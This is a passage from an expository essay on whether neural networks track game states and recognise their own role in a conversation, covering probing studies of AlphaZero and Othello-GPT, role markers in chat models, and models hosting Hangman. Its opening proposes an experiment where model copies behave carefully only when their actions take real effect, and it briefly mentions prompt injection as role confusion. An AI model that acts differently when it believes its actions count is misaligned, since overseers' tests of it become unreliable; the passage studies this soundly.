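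A closer equivalent would leave out the explanation. Two copies of a model could be shown the same two meaningless markers, one when their moves take effect and the other when their moves are discarded, with the meanings swapped between the copies. Each copy would learn what the markers mean only from the results of its own moves. Both would then face a new task, without feedback, in which being careful takes a different form from anything they had practised. If each copy were careful only under the marker that had meant real effects for it, neither the wording nor a habit tied to the old task could easily explain the difference.

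## What do studies of the insides of game-playing networks show?

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network while it processes an input, whereas experimenters who work with apes can observe only what the animals do. The activations are unlabelled numbers, so researchers need a way to find out whether they contain information about the board, the players or the kind of activity under way. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict one property from the activations.

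### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a chess network registers check, meaning that an enemy piece is attacking the king of the player to move. We run the network on many positions and record the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the computation. We label each position 1 if the king is in check and 0 if it isn't. A linear probe then predicts the label with this formula:

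p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. To get w·h, we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The number *b* is a constant. The sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so we can read *p* as the probability that the king is in check. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to bring *p* close to the labels, but doesn't change the network.

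Here is an invented example with only two activations.

| Position | h | p if w = (2, −1), b = −1 | p if w = (4, 2), b = −3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in check | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 2, in check | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3, not in check | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4, not in check | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With the first set of weights, position 2 gives 2×0.5 − 1×1.0 − 1 = −1, and sigmoid(−1) is about 0.27, so the probe wrongly classifies the position as having no check. With the second set, which training might reach, all four positions fall on the correct side of 0.5. Researchers then score the probe on positions outside its training set, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by luck.

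### What a high score can hide

A probe may succeed because of what it has learned itself. Suppose a probe has to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that it could simply memorise that "walk" goes with "verb", whether or not the language model represents anything about grammar. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give every word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the second probe can succeed only by memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

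selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe's selectivity is low, we can't tell whether it relied on relevant structure, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But this measure can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The researchers concluded that they had to re-examine the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels.

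A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, will work when researchers transplant it. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state came. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so they had detected more than timing.

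Even a probe that detects exactly the right property doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain that a network can't add information to its input. An encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original but is much harder to read. A successful probe therefore shows that the network has put some information into a form that is easy to read, but later stages may not use it.

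To test whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes to match. This is called steering, and it is difficult because properties are connected. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so an edit that changes only one of these facts describes an impossible position, and the network may respond erratically.

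### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. It plays chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Its chess network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, took positions from 100,000 human games and trained a probe for each concept at each layer. They repeated this at many stages of AlphaZero's training. Some of the concepts came from the formula that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, and the researchers defined another 116 themselves. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

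They also trained probes on the raw input, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. Many concepts were easier to read from AlphaZero's activations than from its input, so the network had partly computed them. After 64,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, the probes for Stockfish's overall score reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. (An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. The probes failed for some concepts, many of them about pawns.

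The probe's largest errors included 12 positions that it rated as much better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a similar engine, represents the best future moves, and that these representations strongly affect its output in certain positions.

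McGrath's team could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse line that it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations that scored higher along the chosen line. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. To check the general method, they found directions for known themes and pushed the activations along them. This made AlphaZero better at puzzles on those themes, so the directions affected its moves.

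The researchers then tested whether each new concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this training helped more with unfamiliar examples than training on random positions did. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them just as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

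Finally, four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn's new position makes a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing it. But each player seems to have had only 12 or 16 puzzles before and after, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and an answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The study is better evidence that AlphaZero's activations contain ideas people can learn than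 of how much the grandmasters learned.

All these concepts are about chess. They show sophisticated state tracking, including plans and threats. The grandmasters who learned them also knew that they were solving chess puzzles for a study, but they did not learn that from AlphaZero.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

AlphaZero receives the board as its input, so it is unsurprising that its activations contain one. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studies a network that is trained on the game Othello but never receives a board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each new disc must trap a line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game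 was a list of squares such as "D3", with no colours and no rules, and the network learned to predict the next square.

Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and retrained the network. On games with that opening, it still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

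The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Slightly more complex probes, with an extra stage of calculation, were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. Probes of the same kind were wrong on about 26% of squares for an untrained copy of the network, so most of the success came from what the network had learned.

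To find out whether the network used this board, they edited it. They gave the network a list of moves and changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. Then they checked whether the network predicted the moves that were legal on the edited board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted. If the edit had had no effect, the average would have been 2.68. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network could not have learned the legal moves for those boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it computes them from a representation of the board.

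### Does "mine" mean me?

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the other player, which the researchers labelled "mine" and "yours", rather than as black or white. An activation that is high for "mine" indicates a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. A linear probe for black can give that activation only one weight, so it will be wrong on one player's turns. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. They could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, which worked as well as Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

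Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, so a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next, unless it changes colour in between. No player stays "me" for the whole game. "Mine" sounds like self-location, since Perry's shopper also had to discover that the torn sack was his, but we could replace the word with "belonging to whoever moves next". As in Go, that is only a fact about the position.

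Another, simpler reason for the network to use this code is that the rules of Othello are the same for both colours. With "mine" and "yours", the network can find the legal moves on every turn with one set of calculations, whereas with "black" and "white" it would need two. AlphaZero's designers built in the same simplification by hand. McGrath and colleagues report that its input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, and that the program turns the board round when that player is Black.

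The code would be better evidence of self-location if it followed one player. For example, a network might choose White's moves in some games and annotate other people's games. If its "mine" signal always marked White's discs in the games it played, even on Black's turns, and was absent when it annotated, then the signal would depend on whether the network was playing. Nothing in Othello-GPT's training rewards this distinction, because the network is never a player in the games it trains on.

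### How good is the board?

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board, but they don't show that it always does or that the board is coherent. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board can be read. It may be using shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game.

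Later work suggests that Othello-GPT builds its representation of the board from many local rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player places a disc on A4 with discs already on B4 and C4, and pushes the representation towards B4, C4 and D4 all belonging to that player. This is often right, because a disc at the end of a row tends to capture its neighbours, but sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers who traced it thought a collection of rules of thumb was the more likely explanation, but couldn't rule out a more general method working alongside them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites their work as showing that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented.

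A network that keeps track of the board by rules of thumb still represents the board, as a person using such rules would. But rules that apply to particular squares are likely to fail in unusual positions, much as KataGo fails when it has to evaluate a large ring of stones.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed tests that need no probes. They imagine a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is choosing a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal next move more than 99% of the time. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence of state tracking.

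Vafa and colleagues' tests cover more than the next move. Suppose column 1 has one free space on one board and two on another. Playing there once is legal on both boards, but playing there twice in a row is legal only on the second. A model that tracks the board should treat the two boards differently, while the random program treats them alike. This is the distinction test. The compression test starts with two lists of moves that lead to the same board and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.

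Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that had learned to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks chose a possible turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and probes could apparently read the taxi's location. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' predictions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers introduced detours, the networks' performance broke down. The researchers report that models of Othello also fall well short on these tests.

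*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), by contrast, reports evidence that language models trained on Othello do form an internal model of the board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Using a method that needed no labelled boards, they recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier studies provided.

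Both sides can be right, because a network may represent most squares correctly and still get many whole boards wrong. If each of 64 squares is right 99.6% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole board is right only about 77% of the time. One wrong disc can make a legal move illegal several turns later, and Vafa's tests are designed to catch this. A weakness of these tests is that researchers have to choose how probable a model must make a move before it counts as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a method without them, using sequences of moves chosen to expose a model's errors.

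### The missing contrast

This disagreement is entirely about state tracking. None of these studies tests whether a network registers that it is processing a game, and it is hard to see how a study of AlphaZero or Othello-GPT could.

Every property the researchers found varied between inputs. A probe for check needs positions with check and positions without it. Even Schut's method, which needs no human labels, compares lines that AlphaZero chose with lines that it rejected. A probe for "this is a game" would likewise need some inputs that come from games and some that don't, but AlphaZero has only ever received inputs from games.

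Training adjusts AlphaZero's weights to improve its predictions of moves and results. A signal for "this is a game" would have the same value in every position, so it couldn't help distinguish good moves from bad ones, and the network probably didn't learn one. Some activation might happen to equal 1 in every chess position, but we would have no more reason to read it as "this is a game" than as "this is an 8×8 grid".

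Without non-games, the researcher also has nothing to compare the games with. If every training example has the label 1, a probe can fit them with all its weights at 0 and its constant *b* at 5. Its output is then a probability of sigmoid(5), or 0.993, for every input. It classifies every chess position correctly, but its output doesn't depend on the activations and would be the same for random noise.

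The researcher could invent non-games, for example by scattering pieces over the board at random. A probe would probably separate these from real positions easily, but it might do so by detecting nine kings or a pawn on the back row. It might even succeed on an untrained network, since Li and colleagues found that such a network preserves some information about the moves. Success would therefore show only that the inputs look different.

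The non-games would have to look like chess to avoid this problem. Suppose a warehouse records its vehicles and crates in the format AlphaZero uses for chess pieces, and the floor plan happens to match a position from a real game. The network will compute the same activations for both, so no probe can tell them apart. The two programs that learned Number Scrabble and noughts and crosses were indistinguishable for the same reason. A probe can therefore find a difference only when the inputs look different, and then it may be detecting only that difference in appearance.

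Chess arguably gives AlphaZero a relevant contrast, between real and imagined positions, but its network's input doesn't mark the difference. AlphaZero's search runs the network on both the current position and positions that might arise several moves later. In each case, the input contains only the pieces, the recent positions and facts such as whose turn it is and whether a player may still castle. A human player has to keep real and imagined positions apart, because losing a queen in her imagination doesn't affect the game. The network doesn't need to distinguish them, because a good move is equally good in both cases and the program around the network keeps track of which position is real.

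The argument doesn't show that AlphaZero mistakes chess for something else, because that mistake would also require distinguishing chess from other things. It also doesn't show that a system that plays only one game can't recognize its context. A person who had played no game but chess could still compare it with eating and sleeping, whereas AlphaZero's network has nothing outside chess to compare it with.

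### Training on games and other things

An obvious reply is to train a network on both games and non-games. Language models already learn from such a mixture, and researchers have trained probes on them to distinguish tests from real use. The same experiment with a board-game network would be easier to interpret, because the engineers would control everything the network encountered.

Suppose researchers train one network both to choose chess moves and to decide where to send the vehicles in the warehouse. Some grids could belong to either task, so a small mark in the input shows which one it is. Distinguishing the tasks now helps the network perform them, so a probe should be able to identify the task from the network's activations. If changing the relevant activations makes the network treat a warehouse as a chessboard, then the network also uses this information.

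We would then know that the network can tell chess from this warehouse, which is a narrow kind of context recognition and doesn't show that the network has a general category of games. To look for one, the researchers could take the probe trained on chess and the warehouse and apply it, without further training, to activations from draughts and air traffic control. If it still worked, it might be detecting only that two sides take turns, so they would also need to test it on games without turns, such as patience, and serious tasks with turns, such as two crews sharing a crane.

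Even a network trained on many games and many serious tasks might learn to recognise each one separately, as Othello-GPT seems to have learned separate rules for separate squares. Training would encourage it to form a general category only if the right action depended on that category. The engineers could arrange this by penalising every lost vehicle or crate in the serious tasks, while letting the network give up any piece in a game if doing so helped it to win. They could then introduce a new game and a new serious task, with marks that the network had learned to associate with games and with serious work. If it sacrificed pieces freely in the new game but protected the equipment in the new task, and editing its "game" signal made it careless with the equipment, that would be good evidence that the network recognised the context and had some regard for the stakes.

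It would not be evidence of self-location. The same choices would be right if the network were only advising a human player and warehouse manager, so it could choose correctly without representing whether it was making the moves itself.

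## Does a language model know that it is in a conversation?

Chat models allow comparisons that a chess network doesn't. They learn from conversations and most other kinds of writing, and their input labels each message with its source. An experimenter can therefore attribute the same words to different speakers and see what changes.

### How the next token becomes a turn

A language model receives a chat as one continuous sequence of tokens. Markers show where each message starts and ends and which role it belongs to. The usual roles are system (instructions from whoever set up the chatbot), user and assistant. The markers differ considerably between families of models, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists them for several families.

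Suppose a company tells its chatbot to "answer briefly", and a user types "Is Lima in Peru?" For some Qwen models, the software writes the word "system" and the instruction between a start marker and an end marker, then does the same with the word "user" and the question. It then adds another start marker and the word "assistant", and runs the model to get the next token.

| Step | Most probable next token | What the software does |
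|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Yes" | Adds it to the sequence and runs the model again |
| 2 | "." | Adds it to the sequence and runs the model again |
| 3 | End marker | Stops and shows "Yes." to the user |

These three predictions make up the assistant's turn. The model predicts text in the same way when it continues a news article, and if the software ignored the end marker, the model could go on to write the user's next question. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the model continues something like a play script and the software removes cues such as "BOT:" before the user sees the text.

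### Which participant is the model?

In *You've never talked to a language model*, Schmidt (2023) denied that a language model knows which participant in a conversation it is. He compared it to a chess engine. If someone turned the board round in the middle of a game, so that each player took over the other's pieces, two people would be confused and would probably play a bit worse, but two engines would carry on as before. He argued that a language model likewise predicts both sides of a conversation and is merely prevented from writing the human's side. He concluded that the model is the author of the character the user talks to, and that this character is no more real than Hamlet.

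Schmidt denies self-location, and some later evidence fits his view. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines how models track what each party has mentioned. One part of the representation holds what the current speaker mentioned earlier, whether that speaker is the user or the assistant, so it doesn't single out the assistant as the model's own role. That part resembles the "mine" signal in Othello-GPT, which referred to whichever player was about to move.

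Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for a signal that does. (They are not the team that trained Othello-GPT.) They took 150 short, neutral descriptions and put each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. The words were the same every time, so any difference in the activations had to come from the role. For each layer of a model, they calculated this ratio:

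R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS)/2)

D_US is the distance between the activations for the user and system versions of a text. D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to the other two. R_A is small when the assistant version is much farther from the other two than they are from each other. For example, if the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 10 from each, R_A is 0.2. The researchers counted a layer as marking the assistant's messages if R_A was smaller than the matching ratios for the user and system roles in at least 80% of the 75 texts set aside for testing.

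Of 25 models from 14 developers, 13 had such a mark beyond the first third of their layers. The researchers also asked each model who had written the message, with "You (the AI assistant)" as one of the options. Seven models recognised the assistant's messages as their own, and all seven had the mark. If having the mark and recognising the messages were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, gave "you" a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for other messages. Scores on a test of graduate-level science showed no relation to either the mark or the recognition.

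Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models, one of which they tested both with and without written reasoning. When they replaced an assistant message's activations with those of a user message along only eight directions per layer, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in every test. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages as their own, but its effect ranged from 9% to 126% of the original difference between the roles. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits hadn't caused general damage.

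In the most interesting test, a guessing game, the model was never asked who wrote anything. The writer of one message said they had chosen a secret number. If that message was in the assistant's role, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if it was in the user's role, the model should guess. Four of the six models played well enough to be worth testing. Editing the mark changed whether they guessed or replied "Go ahead", and only in the predicted direction.

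This is good evidence against Schmidt's claim for some current models, because they represent which messages belong to the assistant and act on that information. His claim may still hold for the 12 models without the mark. The signal can also depend on superficial features. The format for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages only, and when the researchers left it out, the rate of "you" fell from 79% to 10%, though it was still 63% if the model reasoned first. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when the role markers conflict with a text's style, the style has more influence on which role a model represents.

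The evidence for self-location is weaker than the word "you" suggests. A playwright who writes both parts of a guessing game also has to remember which character chose the number, and will have that character say "Go ahead". The edits show that a model keeps track of the assistant's part, but a playwright could do that without being the assistant. But a playwright wouldn't need a mark that sets one part off from all the others. This mark may come from training, since Qwen3.8-27B has it while Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture, don't. Li and colleagues conjecture that it develops when training rewards a model for distinguishing its own actions from everything else in its input, but they haven't tested this.

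Schmidt's comparison with Hamlet suggests another check. If the assistant is just one more fictional character, a model should represent it much as it represents the characters in its stories. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) broke a model's activations down into simpler features and compared three cases: the ordinary assistant, the assistant playing a persona, and a character in a story. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, which the story characters lacked. This suggests that the model distinguishes speaking as someone from telling a story about someone, which is a form of context recognition. The distinction isn't firm, because the assistant sometimes drifted into the features typical of role-play and stories without being asked to play a part.

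### Recognising one's own words, and one's partner

In the study of roles, it didn't matter who had really written a message. A person can usually recognise her own words even if someone else's name is on them. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that can't do this risks treating its own mistakes as facts the user supplied.

Studies of whether models recognise their own writing have reached different conclusions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them. Panickssery and colleagues found that models have some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability; their models chose the answer that seemed best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which of ten models had written a text, and they were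 right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked whether a text was their own, most scored below 90%, and the high scores came from answering "no" almost every time.

Models may still process their own text differently when nobody asks about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of five chat models' predictions, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. But lower entropy alone could just mean that the phrasing is familiar, as when a person reads an old essay of her own more easily than usual without realising that she wrote it.

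Training as a chatbot seems to help a model recognise its own text. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of a small Llama model did so in a range of tasks, while the version trained only to predict text did poorly. They also found a direction in the activations that they could use to make the model claim or deny having written a text. Such a signal could help a model locate itself in a conversation, if the signal depends on who wrote the text and not just on the style.

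*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that language models talking to other models can also tell which family their partner belongs to, most reliably when it is their own. When the partner's identity was available, they sometimes adapted to it, for example by allowing for a collaborator's abilities or tailoring their answers to a known judge. These results show that a model can distinguish some partners from others. They don't show that it can tell a live partner from a transcript of one, since both would contain the same clues to style.

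### Twenty Questions without an object

Turning the board round disturbs human players because they have plans that aren't visible on it. A model might have no comparable hidden plans to lose if the transcript contains all the information it uses.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A chatbot will write that it has thought of something and then answer sensibly. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had chosen a teapot would say "teapot" both times. The chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones and doesn't choose an object until it has to name one.

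Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and then asked whether it was, say, 4. They repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers, starting a new conversation every time. An honest player who has chosen a number before hearing the question will say "yes" to 4 exactly as often as she chooses 4. The ten rates of "yes" must therefore add up to 1:

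P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models tested, the total was within 0.05 of zero, which means they almost always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about. The total was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, and 1.195 for the largest Llama model. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, with 1.085, but apparently by luck, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. When models did say "yes", they said it most often to 7, which is also a favourite among people.

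Another of the team's experiments is harder to interpret. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer questions such as whether it was heavier than a cat. On average it contradicted itself after about 75 questions, and it got through 250 questions without a contradiction in only 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a fixed object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games, so most of those contradictions must have had some other cause.

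*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model can't reliably host Hangman from the transcript alone. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the guesser suggests letters. Suppose the board shows "_ A _ E" and the guesser tries M. If the secret word is "game", the host must fill in the M, but if it is "late", the host must say there isn't one. A model that has only the public transcript gets the same input in both cases, so it must give each reply with the same probability in both and can't always be right.

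The proof assumes that the same transcript could have followed the choice of either word. A model that always picked "late" would give consistent answers and reveal nothing until someone guessed the word. More generally, a model could work out the same word from the opening message at every turn, because its activations depend on the transcript. The argument rules out a free choice that leaves no record, but not a fixed habit. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have such a habit.

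Baldelli and colleagues tested this by letting a model host Hangman for four turns and then splitting the game into several copies. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the one the model had named or one of four alternatives that also fit the board. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had named, reject the alternatives and not have revealed the word earlier. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret disease while a medical student asked about symptoms. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that each model passed.

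| Task and what the model could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public transcript | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, plus all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, plus short private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Disease, public transcript | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Disease, plus all its earlier reasoning | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
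| Disease, plus short private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

Chat systems usually discard a model's reasoning after each turn. This may be why reasoning models did no better at choosing a number, since any number they chose would have been gone by the time they were asked about it. Four existing memory systems didn't help in Hangman either, scoring between 0% and 14%. They are designed to retrieve what the user and the model have said, and neither had said the secret word. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested a remedy in a footnote, which is for the chatbot to record its object in a monologue hidden from the user.

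In these failures, the models lost track of only the private part of the game's state. They kept good track of what was public, or their answers wouldn't have fitted together at all. Most of them could host the game once they had somewhere to write the word down. Forgetting the word is therefore poor evidence that they didn't recognise that they were playing a game, just as it would be for a human host with no short-term memory.

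Qwen3 32B scored low for a different reason when the secret was a disease, because it often revealed the disease. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training the model to be open and helpful overrode the rule that the patient must keep the disease secret. If so, the model gave too little weight to the game's rules, and better memory wouldn't solve the problem.

### Common ground and the work of reaching it

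Twenty Questions also illustrates what philosophers and linguists mean by common ground. On Robert Stalnaker's account, it consists of what the parties accept for the purposes of the conversation and take one another to accept. We can represent it by the set C of possible worlds that fit everything accepted so far. If someone asserts *p* and nobody objects, the worlds where *p* is false drop out:

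new C = C ∩ p

If the answer to "Is it alive?" is yes, both players drop teapots and mountains from the possibilities. A human answerer also knows which object she chose, and that isn't yet common ground. A model without private notes has only the shared possibilities.

Saying something doesn't always make it common ground, because the other party may mishear or misunderstand it. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan studied how people deal with this, a process they called grounding (here, conversational grounding). *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023) describes some of the ways they do this. Listeners nod or say "uh-huh" while the other person is still talking, and if understanding fails, the parties repair it with questions and corrections. In a chat where each party waits for a complete message, they can't give signals like nods partway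 through, but they can still ask questions and make corrections.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues counted three grounding acts: clarifications, which check what someone meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more; and acknowledgements, such as "I see", which only signal understanding. In one example, a student tells a teacher about being the leader of the class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked on the responsibility.

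The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion for charity. They had GPT-3.5 write a replacement for every message from the supporter, teacher or persuader. GPT-4 then classified the messages, after a check against human labels showed that it was fairly accurate. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act.

| Act | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: people | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: people | Persuasion: GPT-3.5 |
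|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On average, the model used 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people, and it used them in different places. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, its agreement with people averaged about 11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost 0 for clarifications. Two people doing the same task in the support conversations scored about 37.5.

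Shaikh and colleagues suspected the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first on example conversations and then on pairs of answers marked to show which was better. The examples made no clear difference to the model's agreement with people, but the preference training reduced it for all three acts. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per hundred messages and clarifications from 0.5 to 0.9, so this model's agreement fell mainly because of when it used the acts. In other models trained on human preferences, the counts also fell on average. The preference data may explain part of this, because questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

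Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-ups in the support conversations from 10.8 to 42.3 per hundred messages, well above the human rate, but its agreement with people was still poor. All these figures describe models from 2023, and chatbots have changed a great deal since. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that language models still have no stable representation of common ground, but he bases this on their design and reports no measurements.

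A shortage of clarifying questions suggests that a model isn't keeping track of what its partner has understood, which would be a weakness in state tracking. It is weak evidence about whether the model recognises a conversation, since a lecturer who never stops for questions still knows that she has an audience. Asking many questions is also weak evidence that a model recognises a conversation. Shaikh and colleagues note that ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, asked many clarifying and follow-up questions, which it produced with simple rules for rearranging the user's words.

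### Does a model assert anything?

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense, so it can neither deceive deliberately nor say something false in good faith. In their view, a chatbot that writes "I've thought of an object" when there is no object is not lying. Nor is a model honestly mistaken when it claims that France are the world champions because its training ended before the 2022 World Cup, though a person who said this might be. They argue that the chatbot is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person as that person would have spoken after France won in 2018.

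Their position fits the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning. For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends to affect her hearer partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Schlangen likewise requires a language user to connect sentences with the intentions they express. If A offers coffee and B replies "It's late", A needs to know whether B wants to stay awake in order to tell whether the answer is yes or no.

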